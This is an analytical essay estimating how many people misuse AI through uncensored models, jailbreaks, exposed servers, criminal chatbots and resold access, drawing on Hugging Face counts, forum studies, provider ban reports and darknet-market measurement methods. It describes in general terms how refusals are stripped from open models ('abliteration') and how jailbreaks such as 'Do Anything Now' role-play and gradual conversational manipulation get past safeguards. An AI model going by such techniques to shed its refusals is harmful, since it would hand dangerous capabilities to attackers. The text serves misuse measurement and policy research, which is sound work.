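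The program classed 11,598 models as uncensored. The researchers put 55 harmful requests to 84 of these and counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as an answer. The 84 models answered 69 per cent of the requests on average, compared with 23 per cent for 22 censored models. The uncensored models answered 89 per cent of requests about malware but only 40 per cent of those about adult content, so a model classed as uncensored may still refuse often.

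The total of 11,598 overstates the variety on offer, because about three quarters of the models were compressed copies, leaving fewer than 3,000 others. Compressed copies store each weight less precisely so that the model fits on an ordinary computer.

Download counts probably overstate the demand for uncensored models. Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads per model, which implies about 179 million in total. But seven of the ten most-downloaded models, with about 73 million downloads, or 40 per cent of the total, were general-purpose models from the developers Mistral and EleutherAI. The researchers classed them as uncensored because they lacked proper safeguards to begin with, not because anyone had removed their refusals. Most people who downloaded them probably just wanted a free language model.

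In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) searched Hugging Face for terms such as "uncensored" and "abliterated". The search, which excluded most ordinary models, found 8,608 repositories, each usually holding one model, with 43.1 million downloads in total. By comparison, the mainstream model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct alone had 38.4 million. Sokhansanj also gave 50 unsafe prompts to 20 of the modified models, which complied with 80 per cent of them on average, compared with 19 per cent for five unmodified models.

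In another count, 10a Labs used GPT-5 to sort 17,727 search results up to early March 2026 and kept 12,360 of them, but nobody checked a sample of GPT-5's decisions by hand. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported at the end of May 2026 that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024.

| Source | What the count covers | Up to | Number | Downloads |
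|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Models without safeguards, including copies | July 2025 | 11,598 | About 179 million |
| Sokhansanj | Repositories that match uncensoring terms | September 2025 | 8,608 | 43.1 million |
| 10a Labs | Original uncensored models | March 2026 | 3,471 | Not given |
| 10a Labs | Compressed copies of those models | March 2026 | 8,164 | Not given |
| NPR | Models labelled as abliterated | May 2026 | Over 6,000 | Not given |

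Some of the growth reflects how easy these models have become to make. In 2024, according to Sokhansanj, one team had already removed most of the safeguards from a large model for under $200. In late 2025 a developer released a tool that removes safeguards with a single command. 10a Labs found that uploads of original uncensored models rose from about 89 a month before the tool's release to about 338 afterwards. The tool's users published an average of 4.6 models each. Uploads could therefore nearly quadruple without more people wanting such models.

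### What a download does not show

Hugging Face publishes how many times a model was downloaded but not how many people downloaded it. Sokhansanj points out that someone who runs a model on a new device or a newly rented server has to download it again. A developer whose server downloads the model again every morning would add 365 downloads in a year, while a website with thousands of users might add only one, because its operator can serve them all from a single copy.

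Automated copying also inflates the figures. Three accounts produced 52 per cent of the compressed copies that 10a Labs found, and the largest uses a partly automated process that has to download each original first. Other sites copy models from Hugging Face too. Lin and colleagues found a third of the uncensored models they studied on at least one of five other platforms, and Hugging Face's count excludes any downloads there. Most copies seem to get little use. Compressed models made up 47.5 per cent of the repositories in Sokhansanj's survey but only 10 per cent of the downloads.

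A download also doesn't show what the person wanted the model for. Lin and colleagues sorted the models they studied by the uses uploaders mentioned, and many fell into more than one category.

| Use mentioned by the uploader | Models | Share of the 11,598 |
|---|---|---|
| General uncensored content | 5,056 | 44% |
| Sexual or other adult role-play | 3,446 | 30% |
| Adult storytelling | 2,369 | 20% |
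| Unrestricted coding | 807 | 7% |
| Offensive cybersecurity | 413 | 4% |

The researchers call all of these functions malicious, which is too broad. Much adult fiction is lawful, and security professionals need models that will discuss attacks. NPR reports that police may use a modified model to simulate terrorist attacks. Criminal use could also exceed the 4 per cent, since a fraudster can use a general model. Researchers add to the download count too, because they have to download the models they test.

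Direct evidence of harmful use is anecdotal. NPR describes a claim in a pro-ISIS chat room that someone had used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives. It also describes a cybercrime forum where one member recommended an abliteration tool to another who wanted to make scam calls. Neither case helps estimate what share of downloads leads to harm.

### What takes the place of escrow and vouches

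A Hugging Face page shows some of the same information as a vendor's profile on a cryptomarket. According to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), each model's record includes the uploader's account name, the date, the number of downloads and "likes", and a score that the site uses to rank models.

Likes are a weak substitute for ratings. The models that Lin and colleagues found had seven likes each on average, or one for every 2,200 downloads. Cryptomarket ratings normally come from buyers, but people can like a model they have never run.

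The uploader's name seems to matter more. In Sokhansanj's survey, 20 of the 1,303 accounts received 86 per cent of the recorded downloads. Downloads were more concentrated than sales on the drug market Abraxas, where the busiest tenth of vendors made roughly half of all sales. Part of the top 20 accounts' lead comes from publishing more, since they hosted 54 per cent of the repositories, but their repositories also averaged about five times as many downloads as those of other accounts. Sokhansanj suggests that users prefer providers with established reputations. But these accounts may also have started earlier, and a site that ranks models by popularity will send more visitors to those that are already popular.

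An uploader who charges nothing can still have a reputation to protect. The largest copying account takes public requests and has attracted about 3,000 discussions. 10a Labs also describes a company that commissioned the creator of a popular family of uncensored models to make one for its paid service. The creator's free work had served as advertising, much as helpful forum posts do for drug vendors.

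Some uploaders publish test scores. The company reported that its commissioned model refused only 2.2 per cent of requests. It chose the test, but anyone with the file can repeat it or try their own requests. This protects users better than escrow in one respect, because they have no deadline for inspecting the file. A disappointed user has lost some time and can delete the file.

Briefly trying a model would not reveal every loss of quality, or malicious code hidden in the file. Older model files could contain code that ran when someone loaded them. Sokhansanj notes that the format most uploaders have used since mid-2023 is more secure.

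Losing a trusted member also disrupts free sharing less than it disrupts a forum. The second-largest copying account, with 936 compressed models, disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected its data. People who had already downloaded the models could keep using them, whereas members of XSS lost access to their deposits. 10a Labs argues that such removals barely reduce supply because other accounts hold copies. This is plausible for popular models, but the company doesn't say how many of the 936 were still available elsewhere.

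### Applications built on free models

Applications are better evidence of use than downloads, because somebody had to work with the model to build them. Lin and colleagues confirmed that 52 websites ran on uncensored open models. Of these, 37 offered adult role-play and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code; some offered both.

Two studies of GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, reached different estimates of how many applications linked to uncensored models are malicious. Lin and colleagues found 229 applications that used such models and judged 14 of them, or 6 per cent, to be malicious. All 14 were for adult role-play or storytelling. 10a Labs found 1,643 that used or recommended an uncensored model and classed 25 per cent as explicitly malicious, including nine dedicated malware generators. Lin and colleagues checked more carefully, with two people reviewing every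 application, while 10a Labs relied on a language model. The 10a Labs sample was more recent, however, so the lower share may be out of date.

Many of these applications probably have few users. The 1,643 had about 11,600 "stars" in total, an average of about seven each. A star is a public bookmark, which shows interest but doesn't measure use.

### Forum members who give instructions away

Lin and colleagues also searched Hack Forums, XSS and BreachForums for the names of the models they had identified. They found 16,106 listings, but only 32 of them, roughly one in 500, were about uncensored models. Many models have everyday names, such as Capybara, which may explain some of the false matches.

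Twenty of the 32 listings promoted applications. In the other 12, experienced members explained how to run uncensored models at home and recommended 60 models in total. One shared a script for building a free substitute for a paid criminal chatbot. It is hard for sellers to compete with this, because the instructions are free and readers can test the result.

None of the 32 listings appears to have offered a model file for sale. This fits the prediction that free copies would leave little paid trade in files. But the three forums are a small part of the market, and the search may have missed free models sold under new names.

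### Free jailbreaks

People were already sharing jailbreaks freely in ChatGPT's first year. Shen and colleagues studied prompts from four public platforms and tested them against several safeguards. Their work is best known for the "Do Anything Now" prompts, which asked a chatbot to play a character without rules.

There seems to be no recent count of free jailbreaks to compare with the counts of models. Many of the forum members Hughes and colleagues studied said that the Chinese model DeepSeek had lighter restrictions than American models, which gave people who could not find a working jailbreak another free option.

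Some of the advice is now about technique. One member wrote in late 2025 that jailbreaking was "just social engineering except its AI", meaning the user gradually manipulates the model in conversation. This general approach is harder to sell than a fixed prompt because each user has to adapt it. It may also be harder for a provider to block.

Using a shared jailbreak takes even less trust than using a shared model, since anyone can try it within a minute and other members can reply that it has failed. The number of posts is a poor measure of how much jailbreaks are used, because thousands of people may copy a single prompt, or it may no longer work for anyone.

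### Models running on open servers

People can also use models that strangers have left open to the internet. Ollama, a popular program for running models at home, normally accepts requests only from the same computer, but the computer's owner can change this. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* describes a 293-day search with the company Censys that found 175,108 publicly accessible computers running Ollama. When an outsider uses one for free, the owner pays for the electricity.

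Not all of these computers are dependable sources of free AI. In the search, 36 per cent appeared only once, and about 23,000 accounted for most of the observations. Censys' *Ollama Drama*, a separate search, found 10,600, of which only 1,500 answered a test question. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) counted 320,102 public services, but across 15 programs instead of one.

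Very few of the 175,108 computers showed any sign that their owners wanted forbidden output. SentinelLABS found standard "uncensored" instructions on at least 201 of them, or about one in 870. The true number is higher, because SentinelLABS could read only the instructions that were exposed. It could also have missed models whose edited weights made such instructions unnecessary.

### Why some people still pay

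The most common uncensored models have about 8 billion parameters and take up about 16 gigabytes, so they fit on a good gaming computer, and compressed versions can run on a phone. The strongest open models need expensive equipment.

The cost of renting that equipment does not explain the prices of criminal chatbots. The company that commissioned its own uncensored model charges $0.20 per million tokens of input. At that rate, the $50 monthly price of WormGPT 4 would buy 250 million tokens of input, far more than one person could type. Customers of criminal chatbots may be paying for anonymity or a ready-made tool, or they may not know about the cheaper service.

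Convenience affects people's choices even when every option is free. Ollama can fetch and start a model with one command, and 43 per cent of the GitHub applications that 10a Labs found mention it, compared with 14 per cent that mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. If one command makes this much difference to programmers, less technical people may well pay to avoid installing anything.

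Some operators also hide that their models are free. Lin and colleagues describe an adult role-play service with over 14,000 active users that renamed two downloadable models. At least 183 accounts reported paying for membership, which cost $19.99 to $99.99 a month. The higher tiers included commercial models such as GPT-4, so some members were paying for more than free models.

Of the reasons to pay for a chatbot, access to a stronger model is the one most likely to still matter to buyers who are better informed about the free alternatives. Lin and colleagues' earlier study found that in 2023, free uncensored models wrote worse malicious code than the older OpenAI models behind some paid chatbots.

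Epoch AI, a research group, calculates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the gap at about three months on 3 December. The measured gap depends on the test, because developers can tune a model to public questions. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 tests, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. For cybersecurity, Epoch AI estimated a lag of six to seven months in October 2026.

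With open models four months behind closed ones, a capability that only closed models had in August would be available in a free model by December. A buyer who can wait, or who needs only what last year's models could do, gains little by paying for stolen access or a jailbroken service. Open models are already strong enough for some serious attacks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes how the open model GLM 5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates.

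People with ordinary computers wait longer, because these estimates are based on the best open models, which are much larger than the 8-billion-parameter models commonly run at home. Someone also has to remove the refusals first, although that now takes little time. One uploader did this for 72 model families in 79 days. Paid access is therefore most valuable to people who need the newest capabilities immediately or cannot run a large model themselves.

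## Estimating how far misuse reaches

Nobody has counted the people who misuse AI through jailbreaks, uncensored models or resold access. Researchers have estimated the size of other illicit markets from public traces of sales, and police seizures have since shown how accurate some of those estimates were. AI goods leave fewer traces, so estimates of their reach must rely much more on assumptions.

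### From reviews to sales

Soska and Christin (2015), in *Measuring the Longitudinal Evolution of the Online Anonymous Marketplace Ecosystem*, copied the pages of 35 darknet markets a total of 1,908 times and analysed 16 of them. They could not see payments, so they counted each review as one sale. Several large markets, including Silk Road, required buyers to leave a review for every order. The method still gives a minimum estimate of sales, because an order for ten items produces only one review.

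To estimate revenue, Soska and Christin removed duplicate reviews, worked out when each remaining review was posted, and matched it to the listing's price at that time. Vendors who ran out of stock often raised the price far above normal, sometimes to millions of dollars, to stop orders without losing the listing's reviews. Counting one of these prices as a real sale could have ruined the estimate, so the researchers discarded prices above $10,000 and any that were far from the listing's usual price.

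Their results show why the number of listings is a poor guide to sales. On the market Evolution, a few listings had each brought in more than $1 million. Average daily revenue per listing fell from $85.14 in early July 2014 to $19.42 by September, as new vendors joined. Multiplying September's listings by July's average would have overstated sales more than fourfold.

For Silk Road in early 2013, the method gave about $300,000 a day. Soska and Christin consider this consistent with the US government's calculation from bitcoin records that the site took $214 million over its lifetime. They made no estimate for AlphaBay because reviews there were optional. Most AI goods present the same problem, since the websites and Telegram channels that sell them rarely require reviews.

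### Estimating what a search misses

Biologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a later catch. This method, called capture-recapture, also works for web pages. If one search finds *M* items, a later search finds *n*, and *m* items appear in both, the estimated total is

*n* × *M* / *m*

Soska and Christin used a version of this method that compares many copies of a market to estimate how many reviews they had missed. A single copy of the market Agora, which was often offline, captured less than half of its reviews. With ten or more copies, they estimated that they had about 90 per cent of the reviews on the four markets they tested.

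Researchers could estimate the number of AI sellers in the same way. If one team found 40 sellers of criminal chatbots and another found 30, with 20 on both lists, the estimated total would be 60. The two lists would contain 50 different sellers, so an estimated ten would have been missed by both teams.

The formula assumes that every seller is equally easy to find. In practice, both teams will find the sellers who advertise most, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Name changes make the estimate too high. If ten of the 20 sellers on both lists had changed their names between the searches, the teams would have recognised only the other ten, and the estimate would have doubled to 120. Sellers who deal only with people they know cannot appear in either search, so the method leaves them out however many times researchers repeat it.

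### What seized records revealed

Soska and Christin each wrote analysis programs independently, and their totals differed by less than 5 per cent on average. That was a good check for programming errors, but both programs used the same pages, so any bias in those pages would have affected both totals.

Both researchers later joined a team that tested for such bias. Cuevas, Miedema and colleagues (2022), in *Measurement by Proxy*, compared pages copied from Hansa with the market's own database, which Dutch police had seized. Even reasonably frequent copying could miss about 46 per cent of the listings and other items on the site. Hansa's true revenue was $50 million, four times the estimate from the copied pages.

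If the missing items had been typical, losing 46 per cent of all items would have made the estimate too low by a factor of less than two. Other errors must therefore have contributed, and Cuevas and colleagues found that the listings they missed differed from the rest in price, number of views and type of product. Their simulations suggest that a study would capture only 14 per cent of a market on average from one copy of it, and 30 per cent from two. The team analysed the database at Dutch police agencies and never held a copy, according to the paper's *Artifact Appendix*, so other researchers can repeat the simulations more easily than the main comparison.

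Stinenbosch (2019), in *Measuring Darknet Markets*, used a seized database to measure how often buyers leave reviews. Across the whole market, 71 per cent of orders received one. The average was about 80 per cent for drug listings, but only 57 per cent for digital goods and 53 per cent for fraud-related goods, the two categories most like AI goods. At those rates, 100 reviews would represent about 175 orders for a digital product and 126 for a drug.

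Short studies were especially unreliable. Stinenbosch used three days of reviews to predict each listing's sales over a month, and the predictions accounted for only 24 per cent of the variation between listings. Orders followed a weekly pattern, and a listing with no reviews in those three days appeared to have no sales. Sales of stolen access probably vary even more, because a wave of bans can leave sellers with nothing to sell one week and many customers wanting replacements the next.

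Some sales never appear in public. A vendor can create a hidden listing for one trusted customer, who needs the exact link to find it. Traders can also leave the market and deal directly, and *Counterfeits on Darknet Markets* (2022) acknowledges that its own data miss these deals.

Even a perfect count of sales would overstate the number of buyers, because some people buy more than once. On Abraxas, 2,614 buyers made 6,441 purchases, or about 2.5 each. A customer who buys stolen accounts one at a time may need a new one every few weeks, so purchases per person could be much higher.

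### What providers' reports count

Providers can see what people ask their models to do, which researchers who study adverts cannot. However, their published figures count accounts or cases.

Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. Its earlier reports gave 1.1 million for the second half of 2024 (February 2025), 690,000 for the first half of 2025 (August 2025) and 1.45 million for the second half of 2025 (January 2026). Bans therefore rose nearly eightfold between the last two half-years, but it is very unlikely that the number of people with harmful aims rose that much.

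The total includes anyone Anthropic banned for using Claude from a country where it doesn't offer it, and Anthropic doesn't publish a breakdown by reason. It received about one appeal for every 29 bans, which is consistent with many of the accounts being disposable, but innocent owners may also have given up without appealing. Anthropic reversed its decision in 11 per cent of appeals, up from 3 per cent in the previous half-year, so the share of mistaken bans may have risen too.

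Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) shows how many accounts a single organisation can use. It attributes one pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to the Chinese company Alibaba, which it accuses of copying Claude's abilities. It also says that Moonshot, another Chinese developer, used 5,380 accounts over ten days to send Claude almost 300,000 requests from its own customers, who thought they were using Moonshot's model, Kimi. That is about 56 requests per account, but the number of customers can't be worked out from these figures.

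The individual cases in that report came from investigations between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic says they "aren't typical misuse" and chose them because they were notable or new. Google and OpenAI also publish selected cases. When Google reported on Xanthorox, for instance, it did not say how many people had used the chatbot.

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied a larger sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough evidence to show what the user was doing, which may have favoured long or elaborate operations. The share they scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first six months to 56 per cent in the second, though they accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. The sample doesn't show how many similar users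 Anthropic missed or what share of all bans these accounts represent.

### How trust arrangements bias each count

Many arrangements that help buyers and sellers trust each other also make them harder to count. The table shows the errors a researcher would make by treating each count as the number of people with working access.

| Arrangement or practice | What researchers count | Why the count misleads | Direction |
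|---|---|---|---|
| Fake or repeated adverts | Offers | Some sellers deliver nothing, and others post the same offer many times | Too high |
| Free registration | Registered users | Most people who register may never pay, and some register twice | Too high |
| Staged purchases and vouches | Reviews | Sellers praise themselves from other accounts | Too high |
| Optional reviews | Reviews | Many satisfied buyers post nothing | Too low |
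| Private dealing between trusted parties | Adverts and reviews | Regular customers no longer use public pages | Too low |
| Replacement warranties | Accounts sold or banned | One buyer receives several accounts | Too high |
| Pooled access | Accounts banned | Many customers share each account | Usually too low |
| Shared logins | Buyers | Friends use a login that one person bought | Too low |
| Model substitution | Buyers of a named model | Customers receive something weaker than they paid for | Too high |

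These errors may not cancel out. Suppose a provider bans 1,000 accounts in a year. If each account lasts ten days and sellers replace it under warranty, a customer uses about 36 accounts a year, so the bans could represent only 28 people. If each account instead belonged to a relay service and served 50 customers, the bans would represent 50,000 people. These totals differ by a factor of about 1,800, and most of the 50,000 may have done nothing harmful.

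Substitution can also cause a buyer to be wrongly counted as evidence of misuse. Anthropic describes a group that advertised cheap Claude access but sent its customers' requests to another model. Its software also stole the customers' Anthropic logins, which the group sold to other resellers. A customer would count as a buyer of Claude without having received it, and might later be banned for what a stranger did with their account.

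### A worked estimate

The following estimate covers people with a harmful aim who have ever obtained a working restricted capability from a criminal chatbot, a relay service or an uncensored model. It excludes people who misuse their own ordinary accounts and those who steal or buy single accounts. The steps below give the middle case.

1. Fifty paid chatbots with 100 paying customers each have sold 5,000 subscriptions.
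2. If 70 per cent of these provide a chatbot that works, 3,500 remain.
3. If each buyer has paid for 1.5 chatbots on average, those subscriptions belong to about 2,300 people. The estimate assumes that all of them have harmful aims, which is probably too high.
4. Two hundred relay services with 900 users each have 180,000 users. If 1 per cent have harmful aims, that adds 1,800 people.
5. If the 43.1 million recorded downloads of uncensored models average 20 per person, about 2.2 million people have downloaded one. If 1 per cent have harmful aims, that adds about 22,000.

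The low and high cases change the inputs as follows. Most of the values are the author's assumptions and not measurements.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid criminal chatbots | 14 | 50 | 200 | 14 found in 2023; higher values assumed |
| Paying customers per chatbot | 50 | 100 | 200 | At most 84 for WormGPT and about 200 for the leaked Mistral service |
| Share that work | 35% | 70% | 90% | Seven of ten test payments bought access |
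| Chatbots per buyer | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | Assumed |
| Relay services | 20 | 200 | 2,000 | Assumed |
| Users per relay service | 900 | 900 | 900 | Two exposed user counts, of 881 and under 1,000 |
| Relay users with harmful aims | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | Assumed |
| Model downloads per person | 100 | 20 | 5 | Assumed |
| Downloaders with harmful aims | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | Assumed |

These inputs give the following numbers of people, rounded to two figures.

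| Route | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal chatbots | 120 | 2,300 | 36,000 |
| Relay services | 18 | 1,800 | 90,000 |
| Uncensored models | 430 | 22,000 | 430,000 |
| Total | 570 | 26,000 | 560,000 |

The high total is about a thousand times the low one. The inputs are unlikely to be all at their lowest or all at their highest values, so the true number is probably not at either extreme. The calculation also counts a person three times if they used all three routes, and it leaves out people who used an uncensored model through a website without downloading it.

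### Registrations are not customers

An estimate can go badly wrong at its first step. The 2023 survey of criminal chatbots counted 212 services, but 198 of them were free. Using 212 as the number of paid chatbots, instead of 14, would make that input about 15 times too large.

The number of customers per service is just as easy to exaggerate. The leaked Mistral service had more than 4,000 registered users but only about 200 paying ones, so counting every registered user as a customer overstates the total twentyfold. Assuming 4,000 customers for each of the 50 chatbots in the middle case would raise the estimate for this route from 2,300 people to 93,000, compared with 4,700 if each had 200.

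The finding that one user in 20 pays comes from a single service, so it is not a reliable basis for estimating how many registered users pay at others. For a sample of 4,000 people, the usual margin of error would give a rate between about 4.3 and 5.7 per cent, but only for that service. The rate depends heavily on how a service admits its users. A website that asks for payment before it creates an account would have about as many customers as registrations, whereas a popular free trial might attract a hundred users for each one who pays.

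The service that leaked may also have been unusual, because a large customer base gives hackers more reason to break in and researchers more reason to write about the result. Estimates of how many customers a service has depend heavily on the share of users who pay. If one in 20 of the 19,000 users in the alleged WormGPT database had paid, the service would have had 950 customers, but the true share could be much higher. Estimating the share for the whole market would require several complete customer databases, from large and small services with different registration rules.

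### Which assumption matters most

The middle case depends most on the assumed share of people downloading uncensored models who have harmful aims. Raising that share from 0.1 to 5 per cent, with everything else the same, raises the total from 6,300 to 112,000. The assumed number of downloads per person has the next largest effect, moving the total between 8,400 and 90,000. There is very little evidence for either assumption.

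By contrast, increasing the number of paid criminal chatbots from 14 to 200 raises the total only from 24,000 to 33,000. Researchers and security companies have spent much of their effort on adverts for these chatbots, but even an exact count of the chatbots would hardly narrow the estimate.

For the paid trade alone, which excludes the free models, the middle total is about 4,100 people and depends most on the number of relay services. Raising that number from 20 to 2,000 raises the total from 2,500 to 20,000. Okta found more than half a dozen services that sell cheap access through forums and messaging platforms, and thinks the Chinese-language trade is much larger than the English-language one. A search by two independent teams could produce a better count of relay services, because the services have to advertise somewhere to attract new customers.

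A survey of people who download uncensored models could establish how many copies they typically download, but it would be much less useful for finding out how many intend to commit crimes, since few would admit it. Records from a seized relay service would be better evidence of criminal intent, because they could show which customers had made harmful requests and how often.

### From access to harm

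The middle total of 26,000 still overstates the reach of misuse, because some of these people will never try to cause harm and others will fail. If one in ten succeeded, the reach would be 2,600. If three in ten of those people needed AI to cause that harm, AI would have made the difference for 780. Both proportions are invented, and the evidence about them is limited.

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that 67 per cent of the malicious users whose accounts Guru and colleagues studied wrote malicious software with AI. Only 6.5 per cent used it to move between computers inside a network they had already broken into. Malicious software harms no one until somebody uses it, so most of these accounts are stronger evidence of preparation than of success.

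The study also suggests that AI helps less skilled attackers. The least skilled users used about 16 different hacking techniques on average, compared with 20 for the most skilled. Guru and colleagues found only a weak relationship between a user's technical skill and the rest of their risk score. However, Claude itself judged each user's skill from their requests and tool use, and asking for a technique doesn't show that the person could use it successfully.

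Hughes and colleagues studied criminal forums and reached a different conclusion. They found that AI mainly helped people who already had technical skills, while beginners found ready-made scripts more useful than writing code with a chatbot. The clearest changes were in activities that criminals had already automated, such as manipulating search results, running fake social media accounts and some romance scams. Both findings could be right if most beginners gain little from AI but a few persistent ones gain a lot, since those few would be more likely to appear in Anthropic's sample. The main forum data also end in December 2025, before some of the more capable models were available.

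AI-assisted attacks can succeed. In the spring of 2026, according to Anthropic, a French-speaking activist used Claude to attack European political parties and media organisations. The attacker used one method to break into at least four websites, and copied about 140,000 records from a campaign platform, some of which showed people's political opinions. In another case, suspected members of the extortion group ShinyHunters broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

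Access to AI did not guarantee success. One criminal attacked around 30 AI companies in four days, trying to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but never gained access to it. Anthropic's report probably includes few people who achieved nothing, because they would rarely be notable. Positive Technologies and ITMO University collected 55 documented cases of AI in cyberattacks. Five involved models working with little or no human help, and those five include lawful searches for software flaws and tests that went wrong. Neither collection can show how often attempts succeed, because nobody knows how many went unrecorded.

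We also learn little about the trade's ordinary customers from the successful attackers. The activist worked for a month entirely on stolen API keys, but found them with a purpose-built scanner instead of buying them. The ShinyHunters affiliates stole keys from organisations they had already attacked. People with these skills don't need a forum's escrow or a reseller's warranty, so even a complete list of buyers would leave them out.

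The number of people involved is a poor measure of total harm. One breach affected 200 organisations, while a hundred people who each sent a few unsuccessful phishing emails might have caused almost no harm. The damage can therefore be serious even when the estimated reach is low.

### The case for a large reach

The best argument that misuse reaches many people is that researchers have often underestimated illicit markets. On Hansa, researchers who carefully measured public pages found only a quarter of the revenue. AI goods are harder to observe than drugs, because sellers can use private messages, buyers rarely leave reviews and nothing has to go through the post. A fourfold correction would raise the middle estimate for paid chatbots from 2,300 to 9,200 people. But the correction may not apply to AI goods, since it was for revenue rather than people and came from one market.

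Supply doesn't seem to limit the trade either. Resellers can obtain accounts by the thousand, and when Anthropic banned the pool it attributed to Alibaba, the requests quickly moved to another. The supply of free models is even less limited. Their users would be the majority in all three cases, and those who run the models at home don't appear in any seller's records or provider's bans.

John Hultquist of Google Threat Intelligence Group said that every threat actor was using AI, as 龙 reported in *黑客盯上AI“金矿”*. The same article notes that Anthropic had found attempts at malicious use in more than 20 countries. If Hultquist is right, the number of people who misuse AI is limited mainly by the number of criminals. But his claim includes people who use ordinary accounts to write code or translate messages, so it does not show that many of them buy jailbreaks or stolen access.

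### The case for a small reach

The case that misuse has limited reach is strongest for criminal chatbots. The 2023 survey found only 14 paid services, WormGPT had at most 84 paying customers over several weeks, and users often complained about such products. The industry could grow many times over and still have only a few thousand customers.

Hughes and colleagues give another reason to expect limited demand. New hackers learn from other people and value belonging to a community as much as the knowledge, so a chatbot that answers forbidden questions replaces only part of what a forum offers. Criminals also already have large collections of working scripts. The researchers found that most criminals who adopted AI preferred mainstream products, and that the restrictions on these products prevented some harm.

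This preference reduces the reach of the illicit trade more than that of misuse as a whole. All 832 users in Anthropic's study used Claude accounts, and 80 per cent had misused Claude Code, the company's ordinary programming tool. Some may have bought their accounts or broken into them, but many could simply have signed up. A provider could therefore shut down every seller of criminal chatbots without affecting much of the misuse it detects.

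The evidence for relay services and free models also fits a small reach. Most relay customers seem to want a discount or access from a blocked country, and uploaders of uncensored models mention adult fiction and role-play far more often than hacking. If only one user in a thousand had a harmful aim, the middle total would fall from 26,000 to about 4,700, and half of those people would be customers of criminal chatbots.

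The evidence suggests that paid criminal chatbots reach few people, probably thousands rather than hundreds of thousands. The reach of misuse through free models is less certain because nobody has measured how many people use them or what share intend harm. Providers could begin to estimate how many people misuse ordinary accounts by publishing the number of distinct operators they find after linking related accounts.
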